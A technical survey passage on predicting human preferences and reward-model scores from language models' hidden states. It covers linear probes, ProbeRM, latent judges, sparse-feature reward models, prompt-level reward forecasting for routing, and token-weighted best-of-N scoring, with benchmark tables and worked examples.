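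Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, (2, 1) for the first response and (1, 3) for the second, and the weights are (0.6, −0.1). The scores are 1.1 and 0.3, which differ by 0.8. Subtracting the vectors first gives (1, −2), and the weighted sum is again 0.8. A difference of 0.8 means the first response has a 69% chance of being preferred.

A logistic regression normally also includes a constant *b*. Here it would give a fixed advantage to whichever response comes first in the subtraction. The sign-reversed copies prevent this. For a difference Δ, the two copies together contribute

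$$-\log\sigma(\langle w,\Delta\rangle+b)\;-\;\log\sigma(\langle w,\Delta\rangle-b)$$

to the loss. Replacing *b* with −*b* leaves the sum unchanged, and the loss is bowl-shaped in *b*, so its lowest point is at *b* = 0. What remains is twice the usual reward-model loss for that pair.

The probe can therefore score a single response even though it learned from pairs. It also has the Bradley-Terry model's limitations with cycles and with comparisons across prompts. Kirin points out that a linear probe can't show whether the reader internally compares the responses or scores them separately, because both give the same result.

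### What changes when the base stays fixed

A linear probe can only reweight features that the model already computes, whereas fine-tuning also changes the layers below the score and so can create features that separate good responses from bad ones.

Developing probes takes little compute because a developer can run the reader once, save the hidden states and then try many probes on them. A probe's loss is a bowl-shaped function of its weights, so the fit doesn't depend much on where training starts.

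A probe can still overfit easily, because hidden states contain many numbers and there are often few labelled pairs. If there are fewer pairs than numbers in the vector, and the difference vectors are linearly independent, some set of weights will rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. A probe trained on 1,000 pairs with 4,096-number vectors can therefore reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything useful. Developers guard against this by penalising large weights, stopping training early or compressing the vectors first.

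### ProbeRM

ProbeRM, from *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), combines ordinary reward-model training with probes that learn from other models' ratings. The researchers built it on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

In the first stage, they trained each model as a Bradley-Terry reward model on 95,017 pairs from an older Skywork dataset and HelpSteer3-Preference. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by training only small matrices added to the model's layers. They then froze all the weights.

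To define quality for the second stage, the team had GPT-6.1-Sol write a rubric meant to explain the human choice in each of 70 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. Qwen3-8B then used the rubric to judge the pair without seeing the label. If it chose the wrong response, GPT-6.1-Sol revised the rubric, up to ten attempts. This produced 68 working rubrics, which the team condensed into 25 criteria under five headings: accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context and style.

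GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash then rated both responses in each of 10,000 pairs under every heading, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the team averaged the two models' ratings. The team trained five probes, one per heading, on 9,400 of these pairs and used the other 600 to decide when to stop training. The probes learned to predict ratings of single responses, so this stage didn't use the preference labels.

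Each probe reads hidden states from six layers. At each layer it takes the hidden state of the token that ends the response and the average over the response's tokens. For the larger model this adds up to 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 numbers. If *z* is that list after rescaling, the rating under heading *k* is

$$s_k=1+4\,\sigma\big(\langle w_k,z\rangle+b_k\big)$$

which always lies between 1 and 5. The final score is the plain average of the five ratings. The reader processes each response once and writes no text, so ProbeRM is much faster than judges that write out their reasoning.

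Wang and colleagues tested ProbeRM on three public benchmarks and on 1,000 pairs of responses from educational software, in which schoolteachers had picked the better response. They also ran the other predictors on the teachers' pairs.

| Predictor | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM, 4B | 68.2% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 66.0% |
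| ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Older Skywork reward model, 8B | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| GLM5.3-flash, prompted | 68.8% | 61.6% | 79.9% | 60.1% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 52.3% | 51.3% | 70.6% | 54.4% | 57.2% |

The teachers' choices are the most direct test of human preference here, since the public benchmarks mostly measure correctness, safety and instruction following. ProbeRM's lead is clearest on the teachers' choices, although the scoring counts ties and unreadable verdicts as errors, which lowers the prompted judges' scores. The paper doesn't report how often two teachers agreed, so 64.4% could be close to the highest achievable accuracy or far below it.

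The older Skywork model still leads on RewardBench 2, and newer reward models are much stronger. The Skywork-Reward-V2 model that shares ProbeRM's Qwen3-8B base was trained on 26 million curated pairs and scores 8 to 10 points higher than ProbeRM on each of the three public benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the two papers' scores for the older Skywork model differ by as much as 5 points, but that difference is too small to explain the whole gap. With enough good pairs, fine-tuning the base model appears to work better than training a probe on it.

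### Where ProbeRM's accuracy comes from

Wang and colleagues removed or changed one part of the system at a time. The table shows the resulting four-benchmark means.

| Version | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| Probes on the original model, without the first stage | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| First-stage reward model alone, without probes | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| One probe for the average rating instead of five | 65.9% | 67.0% |
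| Last layer only | 65.2% | 67.9% |
| End-of-response token only | 65.3% | 67.7% |
| Average over response tokens only | 64.0% | 65.9% |

The first stage adds only one or two points. Probes trained with 9,400 rated pairs on the original model did about 3.5 points better than a reward model trained on ten times as many labelled pairs. Much of ProbeRM's advantage may therefore come from the ratings by GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, which contain more information than a single choice and reflect the judgments of two strong models.

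The extra hidden states are a less likely explanation, since using only the last layer or only the final token lowers accuracy by less than a point. But the first-stage reward model may also be a weak baseline. The older Skywork model, which was trained on much of the same data but from a different base model, averages 64.7%. A more direct test would fit the same probes to the preference labels of the 9,400 pairs, but the ablations don't include this. The comparison also leaves out the two rating models, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy the probes retain.

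Using five probes instead of one adds 0.2 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. Their main benefit is that a developer can see which ratings raised or lowered a score. To check that each rating measures what its name suggests, the team had DeepSeek-4.1-flash damage 200 good responses in five ways, and people corrected the edits. The matching probe's rating fell the most each time.

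Introducing factual errors lowered the accuracy rating by only 0.15 on the five-point scale and the overall score by 0.10, while making the responses unclear lowered the overall score by 0.73. The unclear versions may have been worse overall, but a developer who cares about factual accuracy should test whether a well-written false answer can score higher than a clumsy true one.

### Reading a judge before it writes a rating

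ProbeRM gives its language model only the prompt and the response. Other methods also ask the model to judge the response, then use its hidden states at the point where its answer would begin. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) call such predictors Latent Judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*.

Training a probe on hidden states is meant to avoid two problems with written ratings. First, a judge's ratings of the same response vary. Across ten sampled ratings, even the most consistent of 12 judges gave its most common rating only 70–80% of the time. Second, judges often give both responses in a pair the same rating. On a 1–10 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the response GPT-4 preferred higher in 61.2% of pairs and gave equal ratings in another 27.1%.

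Girrbach and colleagues compared three alternatives. The first averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The second uses the probability of the answer "yes" when the model is asked whether the response is good. The third fits a probe to the hidden state at the position where the rating would appear. Each method gives the same result on every run and rarely produces ties. The table shows average pairwise accuracy over ten benchmarks, with ties in the written ratings broken at random.

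| Judge | Written rating | Weighted average | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14B | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

The probe is the most dependable of the three methods. Weighted averages work as well as the probe for Phi-4 but badly for Qwen3. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, doesn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number or "yes", so its token probabilities are useless. A probe on its hidden states still predicts better than its written ratings do. A developer who doesn't want to train anything can try the weighted average first, but should check it on some labelled pairs.

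The averages are more trustworthy than the probes' results on individual benchmarks, which seem to be in the wrong columns. Phi-4's probe is listed at 88% on JudgeBench and 76% on RewardBench, while the same model's weighted ratings score 69% and 89%. When sorted from lowest to highest, the two sets of ten results match to within three points.

These probes needed no human labels. One set learned from pairs that GPT-4 had helped to label. For the other, the team labeled responses from stronger models as preferred and those from weaker models as rejected. The two sets' average accuracies were within about a point of each other, but the GPT-4 labels were more useful for ranking many responses. On 1,000 prompts with 22 responses each, Phi-4's probe had a rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini's ranking of 0.43 when trained on the GPT-4 labels and 0.33 when trained on the model-strength labels. Phi-4's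 written ratings had a correlation of 0.38.

### Contrasting the two possible verdicts

Maiya and colleagues put both responses in one prompt and make two copies, one ending with the verdict that Choice 1 is better and the other with the verdict that Choice 2 is better. They then subtract the final token's hidden state in one copy from that in the other. This cancels nearly everything the copies have in common, which should leave mainly the difference between a verdict that fits the model's assessment and one that doesn't.

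This doesn't give each response a score of its own, although it looks like the basic procedure. Both hidden states depend on both responses, so the algebra above doesn't apply. The probe can produce cycles, and it needs a separate comparison for every pair of candidates.

A probe can also work with almost no labels. Maiya and colleagues first subtract the average vector for each ending, to remove the effect of the words "1" and "2". They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which the differences vary most, and take it as the probe. They need labels only to decide which end of that direction means "correct". The method depends on the verdict being the most prominent remaining difference, which it isn't in early layers. Performance jumps suddenly somewhere in the first half of the model, while probes fitted to labels improve gradually from layer to layer.

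On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe had an F1 score of about 0.8 at predicting the choice of the majority of human judges, and both did better than prompting the same models. (F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found.) On six other datasets, covering text quality and common sense, the probe trained without labels beat prompting in every case but one, which used the smallest Qwen model.

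With 5,000 labels, probes on three Gemma 2 models also beat fine-tuned versions of the same models. The fine-tuned models were trained on the data once, to write out their choice, so the result doesn't show how probes compare with Bradley-Terry reward models. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to do better than probes when labels are plentiful, which would fit the gap between ProbeRM and Skywork-Reward-V2.

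### Small models as readers

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how small the probed model can be. Its system, INSPECTOR, uses models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict how DeepSeek-V3 would rate solutions to mathematics and science problems. DeepSeek-V3 rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as logic and fluency. The small model receives the same rating instructions, and a simple classifier predicts the rating from its hidden states. Li and colleagues compared layers, ways of combining hidden states across tokens, and types of classifier. Averaging over tokens and using logistic regression usually worked best, whereas in ProbeRM the final token did better than the average.

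The easiest version of the task is to separate high ratings (4 or 5) from low ones. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen3-1.7B on the three largest test sets. Always answering "low" would score 45%.

| Quality and dataset | Test responses | Prompted | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, GPQA | 142 | 50.3% | 81.0% |
| Consistency with the problem, MATH | 121 | 53.9% | 79.2% |
| Logic, MATH | 98 | 51.3% | 83.7% |

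The prompted model does only slightly better than the constant answer, and the probe does far better than both. But some of the paper's most striking results are based on very little data, because Li and colleagues kept equal numbers of responses at each rating level and some levels were rare. The highest score, 96.3% for fluency on MATH, comes from only 27 test responses.

Predicting the exact rating is harder, with F1 ranging from 41% to 65% for the same reader. The probes also transferred poorly. When Li and colleagues trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on the other, six of the ten high-or-low results were no better than 45%. These figures suggest that much of what the probes learned was specific to one dataset, although Li and colleagues describe the high-or-low task as fairly robust.

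INSPECTOR predicts DeepSeek-V3's evaluation of a single solution, not which of two solutions a person would choose. It gives good evidence that a small model's hidden states can be more useful than its written ratings, but no evidence about how well those hidden states predict human preference.

### Selecting a few directions

A developer with few labels can reduce the number of features a probe uses. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction tends to correspond to a recognisable feature of the text.

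Liu and colleagues count how often each direction is active for preferred and for rejected responses, and keep the 128 directions most typical of each group. For a new response, they measure how far its hidden state points along each of these 256 directions, and a small network turns the measurements into a score. The network has about 130,000 parameters, while the reward models and judges they compared it with have 39 to 108 million trainable parameters.

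The probe was trained on roughly 1,000 pairs per dataset, using hidden states from Gemma-2-9B. Comparisons with random directions and with the whole hidden state tested how much the selection of directions contributed.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

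These accuracies are much higher than ProbeRM's because the task is narrower. The first two datasets test safety and the third tests truthfulness, so the better response is often clear. Selecting directions adds only 1.4 to 2.9 points over choosing them at random, and using the whole hidden state without an autoencoder works at least as well.

The argument for sparse directions depends on how well they work on new data. Liu and colleagues used both predictors to filter pairs for further training of the generator. After this training, the generator ranked 79.9% of SafeRLHF test pairs correctly when the pairs were filtered with SparseRM, 78.7% when they were filtered using the whole hidden state, and 78.1% with no filter. Liu and colleagues suggest that selected directions change less when the text comes from a different source. This evidence is weak, because a difference of about one point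 on 1,000 test pairs could easily be chance.

### Steering the reader with examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a related method that changes the model's internal computation without changing its weights, so it isn't strictly a probe. The researchers show the model up to 130 judging examples for each category of task and record the average output of its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from other tokens. A search then finds which heads matter most for the task. When the model judges a new response, the recorded averages replace the normal output of those heads, and the probability of "Yes" is the score.

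Training a probe on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised overall accuracy on RewardBench from 72.0% to 77.2%. Fine-tuning the same model with LoRA on 130 examples gave 73.6%. The probe achieved most of its gain with just 12 examples, reaching 76.1%. Accuracy improved most on reasoning, from 70.6% to 78.9%, but fell slightly on difficult chat questions.

The researchers also tested whether the method can correct a known bias towards longer answers. They had GPT-4o-mini lengthen wrong answers, then paired these with correct ones. The prompted model chose the correct answer in only 1.4% of these pairs. After training on 80 examples of the same type, accuracy was 78.4%. This shows that a developer can change a judge's behaviour quickly, but not that the judge became better at recognising correct answers. The wrong answer had been lengthened in every example, so the model could have learned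 simply to prefer shorter answers.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

An accurate probe shows that a developer can extract information about preferences from the model's hidden states, but not that the model uses that information when it judges or writes. The probe may have found a feature that merely correlates with quality, or a combination of features that doesn't affect the model's output.

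Maiya and colleagues tested this by removing the probe's direction from the model. If *p* is the direction and *x* is a hidden state, they replaced *x* with

$$x'=x-\frac{\langle x,p\rangle}{\langle p,p\rangle}\,p$$

After this change, the weighted sum $\langle x',p\rangle$ is always zero, so a probe with weights *p* gives the same output for every hidden state. The researchers made this change at every layer and then asked the model to judge MT-Bench pairs as usual. If the judgment depended on the direction *p*, performance should have dropped. Across five Gemma and Llama models, the F1 score changed by no more than 0.03.

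One possible reason is that many directions can separate the same responses, so removing one leaves the others intact. SparseRM's good results with random directions also suggest that the relevant information is spread widely through the hidden state. Another possible reason is that the probe reads the hidden state at the token that states the verdict, while a prompted model generates its verdict from the hidden state one token earlier. The later hidden state may reflect whether a finished statement seems right, and that may involve different features from those used to decide what to write.

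Li and colleagues conclude from INSPECTOR that small models may contain knowledge that their written judgments don't show. But their probes also learned from DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so some of the probes' skill may come from those ratings. Maiya and colleagues' probes are better evidence for hidden knowledge, because they find a direction in the model's hidden states without using labels. However, the experiment that removed this direction gave no sign that the model relies on it when it judges.

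## Forecasting before or while the response is written

The predictors described so far all need a finished response. A forecast is made earlier, which is useful when responses are expensive to generate or when a developer has to choose a model before there are responses to score.

A forecast made from the prompt alone gives the same number to every response a generator might write. If both responses in a preference pair come from the same generator, the forecast always ties, so its pairwise accuracy on such pairs is 50%. It can compare different prompts, or different generators on the same prompt. A forecast can favour one of a generator's drafts over another only after the generator has started writing and the drafts differ.

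### Predicting the average score from the prompt

Hasanaliyev and colleagues try to predict the expected reward, which is the average score a reward model $r$ would give to the responses that generator $\pi$ writes to prompt $x$:

$$\mathrm{ER}_\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The study used 1,000 prompts each from chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, half for training and half for testing. The target for each of the five generators is the average score of 32 responses, which has less than a fifth of the random variation of a single score.

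A small off-the-shelf model computes an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises the text. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, then predicts the average score from the embedding. The method doesn't use the generator's hidden states, so it also works with a model whose weights are secret.

The table shows R², the share of the variation between test prompts that the forecast explains. A forecast with an R² of zero is no better than predicting the overall average for every prompt, and one with a negative R² is worse. Each range covers the five generators.

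| Reward model | All prompts | Coding | Mathematics | Instruction following | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant-RM | 46% to 59% | 26% to 50% | 19% to 34% | 23% to 27% | 39% to 49% |
| GRM-2B-RM | 29% to 45% | 51% to 61% | −21% to 18% | 9% to 19% | 24% to 30% |
| InternLM-RM | 22% to 44% | 17% to 36% | 2% to 12% | −14% to 6% | 15% to 25% |

The forecasts are most accurate overall for the OpenAssistant reward model. They are less accurate within most categories, because some of the overall accuracy comes from recognising differences between categories, such as coding prompts tending to score differently from chat prompts. For the other two reward models, the forecasts explain almost none of the variation in scores on mathematics or instruction following. All these figures are for the average score of 32 responses, and the score of the one response a user receives is harder to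 predict.

This success wasn't guaranteed, because Bradley-Terry scores can include an arbitrary offset that differs between prompts. A regression can learn these offsets if they depend on the topic, but not if they are random. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest that refusals may help keep the scale consistent, since training data may give them low rewards whatever the prompt.

### Choosing a model for each prompt

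The arbitrary number matters less for routing. Ridge regression multiplies the training scores by a matrix $M$ that depends only on the prompts and the penalty. If generators A and B have training scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ on the same prompts, the difference between their forecasts is

$$\hat s_A-\hat s_B=Ms_A-Ms_B=M(s_A-s_B)$$

Routing compares two generators' scores on the same prompt, so anything the reward model adds to both scores cancels in $s_A-s_B$. Routing could therefore work even if the level of the scores were unpredictable. Conversely, a high R² doesn't prove that routing will work, because the forecast might only have learned which prompts get high scores regardless of the generator.

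Hasanaliyev and colleagues predicted which of two generators would write the higher-scoring response to a prompt. The difference between the two generators' forecast scores predicted this about as well as a logistic regression trained on that pair. Forecasting each generator separately also needs fewer predictors, since five generators require five forecasts but ten pairwise regressions.

The router sends a prompt to the generator with the highest value of

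$$\widehat{\mathrm{ER}}_i(x)-\lambda c_i$$

where $c_i$ is the generator's cost, taken as proportional to its number of parameters, and λ sets how much reward the developer will give up to save money. Suppose the forecasts are 1.0 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 for a 70-billion-parameter model, and λ is 0.01 per billion parameters. The adjusted values are 0.92 and 0.90, so the small model gets the prompt.

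Routing with the forecasts beat sending every prompt to one fixed model and did about as well as Zooter, an earlier router that jointly learns each generator's chance of winning. With GRM-2B-RM, however, a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category had slightly lower regret than the forecasts at one cost setting.

Average scores can be misleading when the quality of a generator's responses varies widely. Suppose generator A's responses always score 1, while generator B's score 5 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. B has the higher average, 1.5, but under the Bradley-Terry model people would prefer A's response 52% of the time. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training a router to predict the probability that one generator's response is preferred to the other's, averaged over pairs of responses,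 instead of each generator's average score.

Both routers learned from reward-model scores. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, instead built a router called Max from more than 5 million human votes. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, one version ranked first on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. A faster version scored 1495 and began responding more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. Both scores come from human votes on the responses, so they test forecasts against people's choices much more directly than reward-model scores do.

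The gain in preference can be small, though. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that Max sent 62% of prompts with images to one GPT-5.2 model, and that sending the other 38% elsewhere gained 12 points. On this type of scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026), so a 12-point lead means winning about 51.7%. Max finished only 3 points ahead of the best single model, but was more than 20 seconds faster.

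### Reading the generator's state before it starts

The generator computes hidden states as it processes a prompt, so a probe can read them before the response begins. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token at layer 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. One of their prompts is a question about whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone. The model writes an explanation before choosing B, and the probe is meant to predict that choice before the explanation begins.

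The probe predicts only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Ashok and May used a separate validation set to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions the probe still made were right. If the probe's confidence is lower, the generator writes its response as usual.

On 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Average accuracy rose slightly, because when the probe mispredicted the model's answer, the model would often have been wrong. When Ashok and May trained the probe on other datasets and tested it on a new one, computation fell by 81% and accuracy by 2.3 points on average.

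They also forecast behaviour that matters to users more directly:

| Behaviour | How often the probe was confident | Accuracy when confident |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or complying, on a mix of harmful and harmless requests | Over 83% of prompts | Over 90% |
| Answering or abstaining, on questions that may have no answer | Over 15% and over 44% on two datasets | Over 90% |
| Following a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, never on a third | At least 84% |
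| Giving a low-confidence answer | Typically around 4% | High |

The JSON result shows that the 90% target doesn't always hold on new prompts. The probes were also less accurate when responses were longer. They couldn't predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, which Ashok and May attribute to the model lacking the knowledge to recognise its mistake.

Damani and colleagues forecast a reward-model score from the same kind of hidden state. Their target is the gain from drawing one more response in best-of-N sampling. If $q(x,j)$ is the expected score of the best of $j$ responses, the gain from the *j*th is

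$$\Delta_j(x)=q(x,j)-q(x,j-1)$$

A small network uses the generator's last hidden state for the prompt to predict at once how much each additional sample would help. The developer then allocates a fixed number of samples to the prompts with the largest predicted gains. If each attempt at a mathematics problem has a 50% chance of success, the first attempt adds 0.5 to the chance of solving it, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so another attempt would soon help more on a harder problem.

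On mathematics, the method matched ordinary best-of-N with 25–50% fewer samples when the budget was at least eight samples per prompt. On real chat prompts, with responses scored by a reward model, it needed only 0–10% fewer samples, although the reduction reached 25–40% on a selected subset. The reduction is probably smaller for chat because few chat prompts are trivial or impossible. On coding, where half the problems had no chance of success, a small error such as predicting a 1% chance for one of them could lead the method to spend a large share of the budget on it.

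### Forecasting new responses from a finished one

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) predict what a model would do if it ran again. Their forecaster needs one finished response, including the reasoning, so it can't save the compute used to write that response. It could help a developer decide whether to trust the response or send it to a person.

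Levy and colleagues trained models to predict two things about an answer. The first is how often the generator would give the same answer on a rerun, which they measured by running each prompt ten times and recording how many of the other runs agreed with each answer. The second is how much the chance of that answer would fall if part of the prompt were missing. For each target, they copied the generator, added a small output network and trained the whole copy.

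The table shows rank correlations with the measured behaviour of Qwen3.5-2B, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

| Predictor | Same answer on a rerun | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the response | 0.267 | 0.522 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the response | 0.224 | 0.417 |

A strong general model therefore can't easily infer a smaller model's consistency from its written reasoning, but training on the smaller model's past behaviour helps a great deal.

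In experiments on a second generator, OLMo-3-7B-Think, the full forecaster had a correlation of 0.568 for reruns, compared with 0.348 for a version that saw only the prompt, without the reasoning, and 0.475 for one that kept the copied model's weights fixed. The reasoning mattered much less for the other target, where removing it lowered the correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714, although Levy and colleagues describe the loss as substantial on both tasks.

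The forecasters also needed training on the kind of problem they were tested on. When Levy and colleagues left a set of logic puzzles out of the training, the correlation for reruns was 0.005. It rose to 0.438 after some training on the puzzles.

### Scoring an unfinished response

The simplest forecast during writing is an ordinary reward model's score for the text so far. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) did this for 50 prompts from HH-RLHF, using the same OpenAssistant reward model that Hasanaliyev and colleagues found most predictable. The correlation between the partial and final scores was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third.

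*TreeBoN* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different reward model. In one of its examples, a single sentence raised the score by 3.70 points and another lowered it by 2.66. A response with a low early score could still finish with a high one, so dropping it early would have been a mistake. Reward models usually train on complete responses, so they can score a response too low when it is merely unfinished.

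Neither result settles the question. *TreeBoN* illustrates the problem only with individual responses, and the 0.97 correlation may be high partly because much of the response was already written by the third block. If each data point comes from a different prompt, differences between prompts also raise the correlation, because some prompts tend to get higher partial and final scores than others. A developer who wants to drop weak drafts needs to know how well partial scores rank drafts for the same prompt.

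A generator can also learn to make this forecast itself. In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute* (2024), the model estimates partway through a response whether starting again would produce a better one. It learns from preferences between pairs of its own responses, including ties, and each estimate takes one extra token. The developer can use the estimates to drop unpromising drafts or decide whether to generate another sample.

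### SWIFT's weighted average over tokens

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, use the hidden states that a generator produces while it writes. Their method, SWIFT, gives each token a score and a weight. It joins the token's hidden states from all layers into one long list $h_t$ and computes two linear functions of it, the score $r_t$ and a number $\tilde g_t$ that a logistic function turns into a weight between 0 and 1. The response's score is the weighted average

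$$R=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t\,r_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_t},\qquad g_t=\sigma(\tilde g_t)$$

Suppose a response has three tokens:

| Token | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 1.2 and the weights add up to 1.5, so the response scores 0.8. A plain average of the three token scores would be 0.27. SWIFT gives little weight to the first token, which might be a filler word. In practice, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" often had an unusually large influence, positive or negative.

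SWIFT learns from the generator's own past answers, each labelled right or wrong. Training treats σ(*R*) as the probability that an answer is right, so an *R* of 0.8 means a 69% chance. Guo and colleagues trained it separately for each generator and dataset, on 6,000 questions with eight answers each. SWIFT has only a few hundred thousand parameters.

They then used it to pick the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers from three generators. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct, averaged over all nine combinations.

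| Dataset | Best ready-made reward model | Eurus-7B reward model, fine-tuned on the task | SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 52.9% | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.4% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| AQuA-RAT, algebra | 70.2% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Code comprehension | 62.4% | 63.7% | 71.7% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 73.8% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

On MATH, a single answer without selection was correct 45.7% of the time on average, so SWIFT gained nearly 12 percentage points and the best ready-made model gained about 7. The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison because it also learned from answers to these tasks. SWIFT's lead over it is large on MATH and code comprehension but less than one point on GSM8K.

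SWIFT scores finished answers in these tests. Its formula also gives a value after every token, but the results don't show how accurate that value is partway through an answer. A version that uses the generator's logits instead of its hidden states averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as the best ready-made reward model.

In all of these results, the labels marked answers as right or wrong and the tests counted right answers, so SWIFT's 57.5% does not measure how often it would pick the response that people prefer. A developer could train the same design on human choices by putting the difference between two values of *R* into the Bradley-Terry loss. Guo and colleagues did try pairwise losses, which also performed well, but for the same task of selecting correct answers.

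### Estimates of success in the generator's hidden states

Forecasts of success are useful in reinforcement learning. The GRPO algorithm compares each response's reward with a baseline, the average reward over several responses to the same prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents POISE, a method that replaces that average with a linear probe's prediction.

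POISE's probe predicts the expected reward for a prompt, as measured by a program that checks answers. It uses the generator's hidden states at the end of the prompt and during its reasoning, along with the model's uncertainty about each token. Using a response to set its own baseline would bias training, so POISE draws two responses and uses each to predict the other's baseline. Without this precaution, the trained model's average over seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1% to 40.7%. On a broader set of benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.8% for a strong variant of GRPO.

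Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for where such forecasts are located. They trained a small network to predict from one layer's hidden state whether the final answer would be correct, then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights. The forecast stayed about as accurate when it used fewer than 1% of the numbers in the hidden state. They call the numbers that were kept "value neurons".

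The forecast is only moderately good before the first token of the response and much better by the end. Xu and colleagues also identify "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success. If a paragraph of reasoning raises that chance from 40% to 80%, the probe's target is +0.4. A paragraph with a serious mistake gets a negative target.

Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero cut a model's accuracy on mathematics from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large values, and that disrupting those could harm the model for reasons unrelated to forecasting success. Maiya and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing their probe's direction hardly affected a model's judgments.

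### From a forecast of behaviour to a prediction of preference

Turning a forecast of behaviour into a prediction of preference takes a second model, of how people value the behaviour. If every response shows exactly one behaviour $b$ from a list, the expected preference score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_b P(b\mid x)\,v(x,b)$$

where $P(b\mid x)$ is the behaviour forecast and $v(x,b)$ is the average score of responses to prompt *x* that show the behaviour.

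The second factor has to depend on the prompt. Suppose a probe gives an 80% chance of refusal for each of two requests. For a harmless request, a refusal might be worth −1 and a helpful answer 2, so the expected score is −0.4. For a request to write malicious software, a refusal might be worth 1 and compliance −3, so the expected score is 0.2.

When a response shows several features, a developer can give each one a weight. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes rubric-based rewards as a weighted sum $w^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists how strongly the response shows each feature. The expected score is then $w^{\top}\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$, so forecasting the average of each feature is enough to predict it. This stops working if the value of one feature depends on another, for example if people like detail only when it is accurate.

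Errors in the two models compound. Suppose a forecast is right 90% of the time about which of two generators will show a behaviour, and people prefer the response with that behaviour 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the combined prediction is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. A perfect forecast would only raise this to 70%. In the comparison of answers with and without personal memories, users who had a preference chose the one without memories 52% of the time, so knowing which answer would use memories would barely help predict the typical choice.

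The second model can be fitted to votes. *RSI Arena* does this by adding style features, such as length, to the Bradley-Terry model. For each feature, the difference between the two answers is divided by their total, so answers of 600 and 400 tokens give a value of 0.2 before rescaling. The researchers estimate a coefficient for each feature from the votes, and find that people prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. A forecast of length or formatting could use these coefficients, but they describe an association. Longer answers may win partly because they contain more useful information, so people wouldn't always prefer a response that is forecast to be longer.

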